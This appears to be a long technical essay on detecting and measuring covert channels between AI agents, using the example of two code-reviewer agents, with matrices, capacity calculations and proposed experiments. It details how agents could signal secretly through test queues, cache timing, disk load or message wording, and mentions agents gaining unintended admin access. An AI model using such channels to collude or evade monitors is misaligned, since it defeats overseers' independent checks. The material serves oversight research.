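- **Check queue** returns the number of jobs waiting.
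- **Use scratch file** reads or writes a file that only one agent can open.
- **Open change** displays the code under review, which neither agent can edit.

The two agents share a per-minute limit on requests to the test service, and both running tests and checking the queue count towards it. Test jobs and scratch files use the same physical disk. To keep the table small, we assume that nothing else loads the disk noticeably. Both agents can read a clock.

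In this matrix, an R in brackets is an indirect reference from step 4.

| Attribute | Install library | Run tests | Check queue | Use scratch file | Open change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package-cache contents | R, M | | | | |
| Cache response time | R, M | | | | |
| Test-queue length | | R, M | R | (R) | |
| Waiting time for tests | | R, M | (R) | (R) | |
| Disk load | | R, M | (R) | R, M | |
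| Rate-limit counter | | R, M | R, M | (R) | |
| Scratch-file contents | | (R) | (R) | R, M | |
| Code under review | | R | (R) | (R) | R |

The indirect reference to disk load under "Check queue" shows why step 4 is useful. If A writes large scratch files, the disk slows down, test jobs take longer, and more of them pile up in the queue. B then sees a higher number when it checks the queue. A has used only its private files and B has made only a routine query, so someone reading the two operations' descriptions separately wouldn't suspect a connection.

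The matrix also shows that each check of the queue both reads it and uses up part of the shared allowance, so A could learn something about how often B checks.

| Attribute | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Package-cache contents | Candidate storage channel | A can add a library, and B's reply states whether it was there |
| Cache response time | Candidate timing channel | B's install finishes sooner if A has already installed the same library |
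| Test-queue length | Candidate storage channel | A adds jobs and B reads the number |
| Waiting time for tests | Candidate timing channel | A's jobs delay B's |
| Disk load | Candidate timing channel, and a storage channel through the queue length | A's writing slows B's, and may lengthen the queue |
| Rate-limit counter | Candidate storage channel | The more requests A makes, the sooner the service refuses B |
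| Scratch-file contents | Ruled out as a separate channel | Only the agent that owns a file can open it, and the effect of its size already counts as disk load |
| Code under review | Ruled out | Neither agent can modify it |

The code under review can still make A and B agree, since both verdicts depend on it. But its row has no M, so it is a common cause of their verdicts that neither agent can use to inform the other.

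The analyst can also rule out single entries in the remaining rows. One is the indirect reference to waiting time under "Check queue", because B learns nothing from it beyond the queue length. The analyst can also rule out cases where A sees the effect of its own jobs, because A is then both the sender and the receiver.

The reviewers may write to each other about some subjects but not about their opinions of the code, so an analyst needs to apply the verdict that a legal channel already exists more carefully here than in Kemmerer's example. An analyst who struck out every row because A and B may exchange messages would miss all six candidates.

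### What the matrix can miss

The UT Austin lecture *Detecting Covert Channels* teaches that the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels. Kemmerer used it on a timing channel, but he had to add a row for the system clock and work out the timing himself. The reviewers' matrix has the same weakness. Step 4 could not have produced the rows for response time and waiting time. Somebody had to think of them, and the matrix will omit any delay that the reviewers overlook.

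To keep the number of combinations manageable, Kemmerer also assumed a single processor that ran one program at a time and completed each operation before starting the next. Agents in a data centre run at the same time, so one can affect another in the middle of an operation. The processor cache that OpenAI's agents used in October would appear in a matrix only if the analyst had included the hardware.

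An analyst who works from an incomplete description of the system can miss channels. Gligor compared a matrix built from a Unix system's reference manuals with an automated analysis of its source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one of three variables and a third for another. Developers' descriptions of an agent's tools could have similar gaps, because they explain how to use a tool but not everything it changes.

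Tools that trace information automatically through a program or specification tend to raise many false alarms. On Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure operating system, one such tool reported 68 flows that it could not prove legal, of which only 14 led to covert channels. Another reported 117 illegal flows in a specification of about 20 lines, and all but one were false. These tools followed every path a value might take, including paths that the system's security checks would block. Gligor describes a more precise method that takes those checks into account, but applying it by hand to one Unix system took two programmer-years.

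### Noninterference

An analyst can use the matrix to list candidate channels, but not to prove that a system has none. Such a proof would establish a property called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer first defined in general terms in 1982. Gligor explains noninterference by treating the system as a machine that takes inputs from its users and returns an output to whoever entered the latest input.

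Let w be a sequence of inputs that ends with an input from B. Write B(w) for the output that B receives at the end, and w/A for the same sequence with all of A's inputs deleted. A does not interfere with B if, for every such sequence,

`B(w) = B(w/A)`

In words, B always sees exactly what it would have seen if A had never done anything.

The test queue violates noninterference. If A submits two jobs and B then checks the queue, B sees 2, but B would see 0 if A's inputs were deleted. One such sequence is enough to show interference, but a proof of noninterference must cover every possible sequence, including those in which A's action has no visible effect until much later.

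In 1984, Goguen and Meseguer proved the unwinding theorem, which makes noninterference practical to check. Two states of the machine are equivalent for B if B would get the same outputs from both, now and after any of the same further inputs. A doesn't interfere with B if and only if each of A's inputs always leaves the machine in a state equivalent for B to the previous one. The analyst can therefore check one operation at a time and ignore the history of earlier inputs.

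Suppose the company gives each reviewer its own queue. Two states are now equivalent for B whenever B's queue is the same in both. A's submissions change only A's queue, so the number B sees no longer depends on A. But if both queues feed the same test machine, A's jobs still delay B's. The analyst will find this timing channel through the proof only if the model of the system treats the delay as part of the output. If the model leaves out time, the proof can be correct even though the channel exists.

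The property is also directional. If A finishes its review before B starts, the company only has to prevent A from interfering with B, because B cannot change a verdict A has already given.

Systems that share anything useful rarely meet this standard, because the interference is often the benefit of sharing. A package cache is useful because one agent's install makes the next agent's faster. Two agents can save money by sharing a test machine, but one has to wait when both need it.

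On Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, a contributor recalls a colleague's demonstration in which text typed into one process appeared a little later in another, with an occasional X in place of a letter. The contributor concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". If the company instead gave each agent a fixed share of every resource and left unused shares idle, the channels through those resources would disappear, but so would most of the savings from sharing.

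Gligor calls noninterference analysis "optimistic" because analysts use it to try to prove that there is no interference. It therefore suits components that designers meant to keep apart, and is much less suitable for the core of an operating system, which has many shared variables. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the shared resource matrix to the design of a secure system, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, and compared the strengths of the two methods. Gligor cites this work on the consequences of finding that a real operating system does not quite achieve noninterference.

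If a proof fails, the step that fails identifies an operation and a variable to examine. An overseer can also test the equation by comparing what B does with and without A's actions, though this covers only the sequences of actions they try.

### What evaluated systems had to show

The US Department of Defense's Orange Book required a search for covert channels for its three highest ratings. Gligor's 1993 guide explained how developers and evaluators could meet this requirement, and recommended steps beyond it.

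| Rating | What the Orange Book required | What the guide recommended as well |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | A thorough search for storage channels | Analyse the source code as well as the written specification |
| B3 | The same search for all covert channels, including timing channels | Work out how each timing channel could operate, covering every independent source of timing, such as the processor and input/output hardware |
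| A1 (the highest) | Use of formal methods in the analysis | Analyse the source code as well as the formal specification |

The guide let developers choose their own method but ruled out arbitrary, undocumented ones that evaluators could not repeat on test cases they selected. This rule would be useful for AI sandboxes too. If a developer claims that its agents can't communicate, another analyst should be able to find the same channels from the same list of resources and operations.

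Some combinations of operations never occur in a running system, so the guide distinguished potential channels from those that someone could use. Developers of evaluated systems also had to estimate each channel's speed, because the standard allowed slow ones.

The guide left out channels that only administrators could use, on the grounds that administrators must be trusted anyway and have easier ways to leak information. That exclusion needs reconsidering for agents. The agents on OpenAI's package repository gained administrator access that nobody had meant to give them, so an analysis based on their intended permissions would no longer have described the system they were using.

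### When the operations are open-ended

Real agents usually have far more than five operations. Many have a shell and can use it to run programs they have just written. *AgenticOS* points out that ordinary requests to an operating system, such as opening a file or starting a program, are neutral individually but allow almost any behaviour in combination.

The agent's tools are therefore a poor choice of columns. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a security analysis of coding agents, found that limits on which files an agent could reach applied only within the tool that enforced them, so a shell command could still reach the restricted files. An analyst who used one column per tool might have marked those files as out of reach.

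The columns of the matrix should be the requests that the shared services and the host accept. This is close to Kemmerer's original approach, in which the columns were the system's basic operations rather than the programs that used them. Classical analysts already had to assume that a hostile program might combine those operations in any order, and the same assumption applies to an agent that writes its own software. Such an agent can change the contents of a package cache only through a request that the cache accepts, so an analyst can still examine the infrastructure even if the model is unpredictable. This approach makes the matrix larger, and at the lowest level its columns would have to include processor instructions.

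*AgenticOS* proposes reducing the number of operations available to agents. Agents would declare what they need in advance and receive only specific operations, such as fetching a document or running unit tests. A build tool would reject any agent whose code contained a prohibited request. This would give an analyst a fixed list of operations to check, but if agents shared a queue for running unit tests, that queue would still be a channel.

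An agent's operations also change whenever a developer connects a new tool. In Kemmerer's paper, the matrix row that recorded which program was currently running looked harmless until he added an operation that let a program give up the processor early. One program could then vary how long another waited for its turn, which created a timing channel. A company that connects a new memory store to its agents should expect some of its earlier judgments about which resources are harmless to be out of date. A program can recompute the indirect references automatically, so the company could keep the matrix alongside its sandbox settings and update both together.

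The lack of a complete specification for the agent matters most in step 5. The R and M marks describe the system, but a verdict that a reference reveals "nothing useful" is a claim about the receiver. An analyst can read a conventional program's code to find out what it does with a value. Nobody can do this for B, which might draw a conclusion the analyst never considered from a library's name or a number in a queue. An analyst should therefore be slow to dismiss a reference as useless when the receiver is an AI agent.

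In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), models in a four-agent test world found and used each other's results within 20 steps, through a scratch store that nobody had presented as shared. Of 381 agents that had read another agent's results, only 21 explicitly mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning. Those 21 included 14 of the 80 agents that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the 100 that ran on GPT-6 Astra. Searching the reasoning for signs of contact would therefore have missed most of these cases, whereas a shared resource matrix would have identified the store as a possible channel before any agent started work. The study doesn't establish that agents wrote their results for others to read, but it recommends treating every shared cache, scratch directory or memory service as a communication channel by default.

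### Information-flow analysis of agent systems

Recent research on agents has focused on information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data can go. Confidentiality labels keep sensitive data away from parties not entitled to it, while integrity labels keep untrusted data from influencing important actions (*SPA*, 2026). The company could label reviewer A's opinion as closed to reviewer B, and the software around the agents would refuse to pass B anything with that label.

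Labels are hard to track through a language model. When a conventional program adds two numbers, the result inherits the labels of both. But a language model mixes everything in its prompt, and nobody can say with confidence which parts influenced a particular sentence. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls tracking labels through a model an open challenge. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that strict rules can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks.

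FIDES, a well-known system of this kind, avoids the problem by giving the agent's whole context a combined label based on everything the agent has seen. This is safe but coarse, because one confidential item in A's prompt makes the whole context count as confidential, including unrelated parts.

*GIF* (2026) argues that noninterference is too strong a goal for a language model because any token may slightly affect any later one. It proposes measuring how much information about part of the input can be observed in the output, so that a policy can take effect when the amount is large. This measure may suit a long confidential document better than the reviewers' one-bit verdict.

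#### Proofs that do not depend on the model

Other researchers control the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent that has read untrusted data can keep using tools, but labels then restrict which calls it can make.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including those the model writes as it works, and checked the proof by computer. The guarantee allows for random variation in a model's output, but it does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

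Garby and colleagues also found two leaks that escaped analysis in CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks labels through programs written by a model. In the first, a secret could leak through a step the program skipped, because CaMeL labelled only the steps that ran. The second was in a retry loop outside the part of the system that tracked labels. Whether the security policy blocked an attempt could reveal one bit, and the loop allowed any number of attempts. Garby and colleagues conclude that a guarantee based on label tracking covers only the parts of a system where labels are tracked. In the reviewers' case, a proof about labelled values would not rule out a leak through a test queue that the labels don't cover.

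Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 hijacking attempts in simulated banking tasks. It also completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's score. However, these tests covered hijacking, not two agents trying to communicate.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the classical method. It describes a memory store that an agent can use only through a fixed set of operations. Material from tools and websites counts as untrusted, and the agent receives a reference to it instead of the text. A person or another model must approve the exact content at a checkpoint before the text is released.

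The researchers compared two runs that differ only in their untrusted material. They proved that if the checkpoint displays the same things and records the same decisions in both, the agent performs the same operations, makes the same tool calls and gives the same replies. This property is noninterference, with an exception for whatever the checkpoint displayed. The proof holds for any strategy the agent might follow because it depends only on the store's operations, not on the agent's reasoning.

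To reach this result, Jiang and colleagues had to close several small channels in the store. The agent gets the same kind of reply whether a search finds nothing or fails, so the reply can't reveal what the store contains. When the checkpoint reviews several pages of material, the agent receives only one decision, because a decision for each page would reveal how many pages there were.

Storage limits posed a similar problem. If the agent got an error message when the store was full, it would learn how much untrusted material the store held, so the design requires a quota policy that prevents this. Kemmerer had noticed the same kind of channel in 1983. His toy system set no limit on the list of programs with a file open, but a real computer would have to, and a program that got an error when the list was full would learn something about the other programs.

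A store like this could stop A's notes from influencing B without approval if the company classified those notes as untrusted. But Jiang and colleagues' proof does not cover timing channels, and the test queue and the disk are not part of the store.

Studies that list the possible leaks between agents have comparable gaps. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examines seven places where private data can escape: final outputs, messages, what an agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns, shared memory, logs that include visible reasoning, and other products of the system, such as files. It calls the list complete for the threats it considers. The list would cover the number that B receives when it checks the queue, since a tool returns it, but a detector looking for private data would find only an ordinary number. None of the seven places covers cache response time, waiting time or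 disk load. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) fills part of this gap by including the timing of batched requests and of cached responses in its catalogue of risks.

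## How much can a covert channel carry, and how much harm can a few bits do?

Even a slow, noisy covert channel can carry dozens of bits an hour, and a single bit is sometimes enough to do serious harm. Analysts can calculate a channel's capacity, and the Orange Book used such figures to suggest which channels were acceptable in a secure computer. Capacity limits protect long secrets much better than short ones, and they may offer little protection when the sender is an agent that can choose which fact to send.

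### Bits, noise and capacity

The shared resource matrix produced six candidate channels between the two code reviewers, but it gave no estimate of how much each could carry. The usual measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, published in 1948, and starts with the receiver's uncertainty. If reviewer A is equally likely to approve or reject a change, somebody who learns A's verdict gains one bit. If A approves four changes in five, the verdict is easier to guess, and learning it is worth only 0.72 bits on average. This average is the entropy of the verdict. For a signal X with possible values x,

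`H(X) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x)`

An unlikely value tells the receiver more than a likely one, and the formula averages over all of them.

Suppose A signals its verdict through the test queue, and reviewer B misreads the signal 10 per cent of the time. If A is equally likely to approve or reject, B starts with one bit of uncertainty. After reading the signal, B can be only 90 per cent sure of the verdict, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The signal has therefore carried 0.53 bits. This is the mutual information between what A sends, X, and what B observes, Y:

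`I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)`

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains once B has seen Y. Mutual information also depends on how often A uses each signal. If A approves four changes in five and simply signals each verdict, the same queue carries only 0.36 bits per use. Capacity is the most that any pattern of use could achieve:

`C = max I(X;Y)`

In this example, the maximum is 0.53 bits per use, which A reaches by using both signals equally often. If A can signal once every 30 seconds, the queue can carry about 64 bits an hour.

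| How often B misreads the signal | Bits per use | Bits per hour, one use every 30 seconds | Bits per hour, one use every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 120 | 6 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 64 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the number of uses per hour halves the queue's hourly capacity, but doubling the error rate can reduce it much further. When errors rise from 20 to 40 per cent, the queue loses about nine tenths of its capacity, and at 50 per cent it carries no information.

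The table assumes that B is equally likely to misread either signal. With a queue, B may misread only one of them. If A submits a batch of jobs, B always sees a long queue, but if A submits nothing, other developers may fill the queue anyway. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) describes this pattern, in which noise affects only one of two signals, as the basis for a large class of covert channels. If other developers spoil A's "empty queue" signal one time in ten, the capacity is 0.76 bits per use, compared with 0.53 if B misread both signals that often.

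### Whose noise is it?

Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, connected this measure with noninterference by treating a whole computer as a channel. The input is everything the sender does between two of the receiver's observations, and the noise comes from what the other users do in the meantime. He proved that the channel carries nothing if the sender doesn't interfere with the receiver and acts independently of the other users.

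The converse is false. Millen imagined a machine with a single switch that three users can flip. A's flips change what B sees, so A interferes with B. But if the third user is equally likely to flip the switch an odd or an even number of times, its position tells B nothing about A. More generally, if the third user makes an even number of flips with probability q, the capacity each time B looks is

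`C = 1 − H(q)`

where H(q) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. The table above uses the same formula.

If B knows what the third user did, B can correct for those flips, and the capacity rises to a full bit. Likewise, other developers' jobs in the reviewers' queue hide A's signal only if B can't tell whose jobs they are, so a queue that lists each job's owner would remove the noise.

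Noise may also disappear when other users' programs stop running. Gligor reported that other programs can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75 per cent, but not on every machine or at every moment. In his guide, he therefore told analysts to calculate the maximum rate as if only the sender and receiver were running. For the reviewers' queue, that would mean using the first row of the table, even if the queue is usually busy.

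The rate per use also has to be converted to a rate per hour. If B checks the queue so often that A has rarely had time to act, most checks carry very little information. If B checks once a day, each check may carry a full bit, but the hourly rate is tiny.

### Signals that take different lengths of time

Timing channels need a different calculation because the signals themselves take different lengths of time. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, divide the information by the average time it takes to send a signal, E(T):

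`C = max [ I(X;Y) / E(T) ]`

The sender transmits the most bits per hour by using the faster signal more often, although each signal then carries less information on average. Suppose B's tests take three minutes when A leaves the queue alone and nine minutes when A fills it, and nothing else affects their duration. If A uses both signals equally often, it sends one bit every six minutes on average, or 10 bits an hour. If A uses the three-minute signal about 68 per cent of the time, it reaches the maximum of 11 bits an hour.

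For channels without noise, Gligor recommended a method that Millen published in 1989. The analyst counts how many different messages would fit into a period of length t, takes the logarithm to base 2, divides by t, and finds the limit as t grows. The method also works when the time a signal takes depends on the previous signal, for example because the sender must undo that signal first.

One of Gligor's examples came from Secure Xenix, a version of Unix that would not delete a directory containing a file. The sender could signal by adding or removing a file before the receiver tried to delete the directory. Sending a 0 took about half a second, and sending a 1 about three seconds. A simple estimate that assumed equal numbers of 0s and 1s gave 0.57 bits per second. Millen's method gives 0.74, because it allows the sender to use the quicker signal more often. Gligor's guide gives 0.512 for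 Millen's method, but that doesn't follow from its own solution of the equation. For a second channel, whose signals were closer in duration, the two methods agreed closely, at 47.6 and 47.3 bits per second.

### The Orange Book's limits

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Orange Book, gave three rates in 1985. It called them bandwidths, although Moskowitz and Kang object that bandwidth is a different property in communication theory.

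- **100 bits per second.** The guideline called anything faster "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about this rate. It did not seem right to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as an ordinary terminal could display it.
- **1 bit per second.** Channels slower than this were acceptable in most settings. Many of them were deeply rooted in the design of a system, and removing them could be very expensive.
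- **0.1 bits per second.** Wherever possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed this rate, so that administrators could detect a serious leak and deal with it.

These figures were a compromise between secrecy and speed, because the usual ways of slowing a covert channel also slow legitimate work. Gligor later acknowledged that the lower two were "not justified based on any specific policy". The figures no longer have official force, as NIST's catalogue lists the Department of Defense's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), which included the Orange Book, as withdrawn on 1 January 2000.

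The reviewers' queue carries 64 bits an hour, or about 0.018 bits per second. The Orange Book's standard would not require the company to be able to audit a channel this slow. The next table shows how long different secrets would take to pass at each rate if the sender used the channel's full capacity.

| Secret | 100 bits per second | 1 bit per second | 0.1 bits per second | 64 bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
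| A verdict (1 bit) | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds | About 1 minute |
| A 64-bit key | 0.6 seconds | About 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 hour |
| A 256-bit key | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes | 43 minutes | 4 hours |
| A satellite image (2.1 million bits) | 6 hours | 24 days | 8 months | Nearly 4 years |

The key and image examples come from Gligor, who used them to argue that no single limit suits every system. In his first example, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images and has a channel carrying 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate that the Orange Book called high. In an hour, the channel leaks 18 images, less than 0.2 per cent of the total, and administrators would probably notice by then. He considered this threat negligible.

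In his second example, a system creates 64-bit encryption keys that are each used for eight hours. A channel at 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, leaving it exposed for most of that time. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key would expire before all of it leaked. That is five million times lower than the acceptable rate in his first example, so a company has to know what it is protecting before it can choose a limit.

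The Orange Book also applied its limits to each channel separately and did not require analysts to consider several together. Six independent channels like the reviewers' queue would carry about 0.11 bits per second in total, just over the rate at which the guideline called for a record. The reviewers' six candidates would carry less than that if some of them reveal the same thing. For example, B may learn only that A has installed a library from both the contents of the package cache and its response time.

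### Short messages

Capacity measures a channel's average rate over a long period, so it is a poor guide to short messages. Moskowitz and Kang illustrated this with an imaginary error-free channel that carries one bit per use. The first use takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on, so sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so the channel's capacity is zero, even though it can send a four-bit message in 15 ticks.

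They also described a channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, although those 100 bits may include everything that mattered. A shared resource could behave like this if the agents could use it only once, shortly before an administrator closed it.

Capacity can also understate how many uses of the channel a short message needs, because the codes that approach capacity work on long messages. If B misreads the queue 45 per cent of the time, the capacity is about one bit per 138 uses. But an agent sending a one-bit verdict has no long message to encode, so it can only repeat the bit, about 250 times for 94 per cent confidence.

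Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed that designers set a small message criterion as well as a capacity limit. The criterion specifies how long a message the system may leak, how quickly, and how accurately. Designers can tighten it when the information becomes more sensitive. For example, the company might reject any channel through which B could learn a one-bit verdict within two hours with more than 55 per cent accuracy.

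The reviewers' queue would fail this test the first time A used it, because B reads the signal correctly 90 per cent of the time. If A repeats the signal and B takes the majority reading, B is right 97 per cent of the time after three readings and 99 per cent after five, which take two and a half minutes. The Orange Book would have allowed the same channel without requiring a record of its use.

A later study, *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, similarly distinguishes systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information gets out from those that fail only if information keeps leaking at a high enough rate. The two reviewers belong to the first group, and the satellite system belongs to the second. The study also challenges Shannon capacity as the traditional measure.

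Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that most systems that separate several levels of secrecy should have no covert channels at all, because slowing a channel only makes a spy wait longer than a legitimate user. In their example, a channel delivers one answer every 17 minutes and is wrong a quarter of the time, but a spy who keeps asking the same yes-or-no question can be 99 per cent sure of the answer in about five hours. Even a channel that leaks a millionth of a bit per second would deliver the answer in less than twelve days.

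They accepted slow channels in a few cases, such as military information that stops being secret before it can leak. The code review has a similar deadline. A's verdict has to stay hidden only until B submits its own, so a channel that took twelve days to deliver it would be harmless. The queue is a problem because it delivers the verdict in minutes, while B is still reading the code.

### Choosing the most harmful bit

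In a June 2026 note, Schroeder de Witt asks what a limit on leakage is worth when the sender can reason about consequences. He starts from Lampson's example of a service that could hide a customer's data in its bill. If the customer can check only that the bill looks roughly right, her only remaining guarantee in the classical setting is a limit on how much the service's owner might learn from it. She can calculate this limit by multiplying the channel's capacity by the number of messages.

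Schroeder de Witt then makes the service and the owner strategic agents that can reason about what to send or how to interpret it, and that share a good deal of knowledge about the world. The customer's file may contain thousands of details of little value and one fact that could do her great harm, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan. If both agents recognise that this is the question that matters, the service doesn't have to explain which question it is answering. It can use the channel's whole capacity for the answer, which may be a single bit.

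A limit of ten bits would offer very uneven protection. Ten bits taken at random from a large file would probably be worthless, but ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers could reveal a diagnosis, a debt and a criminal record. Schroeder de Witt objects to the conclusion that a small leak can do only a little harm, not to the capacity calculation itself.

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1974 how a small private signal can coordinate people's choices. If two agents know the same two plans, one bit is enough to signal which to follow. The damage may then come from what they do together, rather than from an outsider learning a secret.

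According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if the designer can also show at least one of three things:

- The sender is not strategic, so it will not pick out the most damaging fact.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge or expectations to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

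Ordinary limits on capacity often satisfy the last condition if the harm is spread over many bits, as with the satellite images, but are much less likely to if the harm depends on one answer.

Schroeder de Witt agrees that these agents are compressing data. Their shared knowledge is the codebook, and classical theory has always allowed the sender to use any code. But ordinary compression aims to preserve as much of a message as possible, whereas these agents choose what to preserve according to the damage it will do. Capacity measures only how many bits get through, so it does not reflect this difference.

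This reply is convincing, but the problem is less new than the contrast between programs and agents suggests. Schroeder de Witt writes that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to any other part of a file. Security researchers, however, have long worried about hostile programs hidden in useful software, and an attacker could easily write one to look for the credit score. Proctor and Neumann's spy with a yes-or-no question was already a case of enormous harm from one bit. An agent differs in that nobody has to choose the question in advance. It can read a file that no attacker has seen, work out which fact in it matters most, and send it.

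Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers could already measure a leak by its value to an attacker rather than its size. In those methods, the analyst specifies beforehand what the attacker wants. An overseer may not be able to do this for agents that decide for themselves which fact is most useful.

The overseer's tools will also improve, and better monitors may find more channels and narrow them further. Schroeder de Witt expects this to help less than it seems, because more capable agents will get more out of whatever capacity is left. His note contains no experiment comparing the two effects, so this is a prediction. A capable overseer might also get better at identifying which facts would do the most harm, and could protect those first.

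The second condition is the least certain in practice. Language models often coordinate well when they have to choose the same option, but agreeing on which fact in a confidential file would do the most damage is harder. The argument shows that a limit on leakage doesn't guarantee a limit on harm, but not how often two agents would manage to do serious harm within that leakage limit.

### A verdict and a secret key

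None of the three conditions helps the company much with its code reviewers. A and B need no special insight to choose a damaging fact, because their task is a single question and both know it. The sender doesn't need to be strategic either. If A habitually runs extra tests when it has doubts, the length of the queue reveals its verdict even if A never decides to send it. So the first condition alone is not enough to make the limit meaningful.

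The remaining condition, on entropy, needs a strict reading. If A is equally likely to approve or reject, the verdict has an entropy of one bit. One use of the queue has a lower capacity, 0.53 bits, yet B can still name the verdict correctly nine times in ten. Schroeder de Witt adds that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which for a strategic sender means removing the channel rather than reducing its capacity.

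With the error rates used earlier, both reviewers approve 1% of dangerous changes if they are independent and 10% if B always copies A. If B follows the noisy queue after a single reading, they both approve 9%. The noisy channel has about half the capacity of a perfect one but causes eight ninths of the increase in approved dangerous changes.

By contrast, a single fact about a randomly chosen 256-bit encryption key helps an attacker little. Each leaked bit halves the number of keys left to try. After 20 bits, 2²³⁶ keys remain, which is still far too many to search.

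B misreads the weakest working channel in the first table 45 per cent of the time and can use it only once every ten minutes. Over a two-hour review, that channel would still raise B's chance of guessing A's verdict from 50 to 63 per cent, above the 55 per cent limit that the company might have set. But it would need about eight months to carry the key. If the company replaced the key every day, only about one bit of each key would leak before that key became useless.

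This protection depends on the key being random as well as long. If the secret is instead a 20-character manufacturer's default password that somebody forgot to change, an agent that already knows the default needs only one bit to learn whether it still works.

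## How can hidden communication be told apart from agents merely behaving alike?

An overseer can tell hidden communication from similar behaviour by changing what one agent knows and checking whether another agent then acts differently. Records alone are rarely enough, because copies of one model working on the same task tend to act alike even without communicating. Timing records, the agents' written reasoning and measurements from inside the model can still help an overseer choose what to test. All of them produce false alarms, and the number of false alarms grows quickly as more agents are compared.

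### What a message monitor misses

Let S be reviewer A's opinion of the code, M the full text of the messages between the two reviewers, and R what reviewer B does, such as approving the change. A message monitor sees only M. It misses any information about S in B's behaviour that the messages don't account for:

`I(S;R|M) = H(R|M) − H(R|M,S)`

The first term on the right is the overseer's uncertainty about B's behaviour after reading the messages. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the overseer also learns A's opinion. Their difference is the mutual information used to calculate capacity, except that the analyst computes it separately for each set of messages and averages the results.

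Suppose the messages discuss only a broken test machine, and an overseer who has read them still thinks B is equally likely to approve or reject. If knowing A's opinion would let the overseer predict B's verdict nine times in ten, the overseer is missing 0.53 bits of information about that verdict, which is as much as one use of the noisy test queue can carry.

M includes the exact wording of the messages. If A hides its verdict in its choice of phrases and B acts on those phrases, the verdict adds no information about B's action beyond what is in the full text, so I(S;R|M) is zero. A person reading for the ordinary meaning would still miss the signal. The formula therefore measures only communication outside the messages, and steganography needs a separate test.

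### Why matching behaviour proves little

A value above zero does not establish that A and B communicated. Suppose half of all changes are sound and half faulty, and each reviewer approves 90 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the faulty ones. With no contact, they reach the same verdict 82 per cent of the time, and A's verdict carries 0.32 bits about B's. If B instead learned A's verdict from a test queue that it misread one time in five, it would gain only 0.28 bits. Two isolated reviewers can therefore look more closely connected than two that share a channel.

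The quality of the code is the common cause here. An analyst who examined sound and faulty changes separately would find no correlation between the reviewers' verdicts. To do this with real logs, however, the analyst would have to know every common cause, including the reviewers' shared habits, the documentation both read and slowdowns on the model's server. They would also need many reviews of the same change, and a company normally has only one.

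Controlling for the messages can create a false connection. Suppose A asks B which test machine is working, either because the machines are unreliable that day or because A has doubts and wants extra tests. Unreliable machines also make B's tests fail, so B rejects more changes. Among the reviews that contain this question, any in which A had no doubts must have happened on a day when the machines were unreliable. In these reviews, A's confidence therefore predicts B's rejections, even though A has not told B how confident it is.

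The Artifactory case is an example of this problem. METR quotes a message from each of the two July boards in which an agent announced the same discovery, that a published paper revealed how the test generated its answers. An agent could have carried the news from one board to the other, or agents on both boards could have read the paper independently. It's impossible to tell from the record which happened, because METR doesn't know when the message on the less popular board appeared.

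### Changing what one agent knows

The company can remove the common causes by choosing A's opinion at random. For the two reviewers, the experiment would run as follows:

1. Record the messages from one ordinary review and check that none of them concerns the verdict.
2. Before each run, restore both sandboxes, the package cache and the test queue to the same saved state.
3. Toss a coin to choose a private briefing for A. One briefing reports that a security team found a serious fault in the change, and the other reports that the team found nothing wrong.
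4. Let A work normally with its tools, but give B the recorded messages instead of anything new that A writes. Give A the recorded replies in the same way.
5. Note B's verdict, and repeat.

The messages are the same in every run, so they can't explain a difference between the two groups of runs. The code, the reviewers' training and a busy server can't explain it either, because none of them affects the coin flip that decides whether A reads the damning briefing. If B rejects the change more often when A has read that briefing, A's knowledge must have reached B or affected B's work by another route.

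If the software delivers the recorded messages at fixed times, the experiment will not detect a signal in the timing of messages. The company could repeat the experiment, delivering the same recorded words whenever A tries to send a message.

Several controls help to interpret the result:

| What the company changes | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Gives A the same briefing in both groups | How large a difference chance alone produces |
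| Gives B its own host, cache and queue | Whether the briefing is reaching B through a mistake in the experiment |
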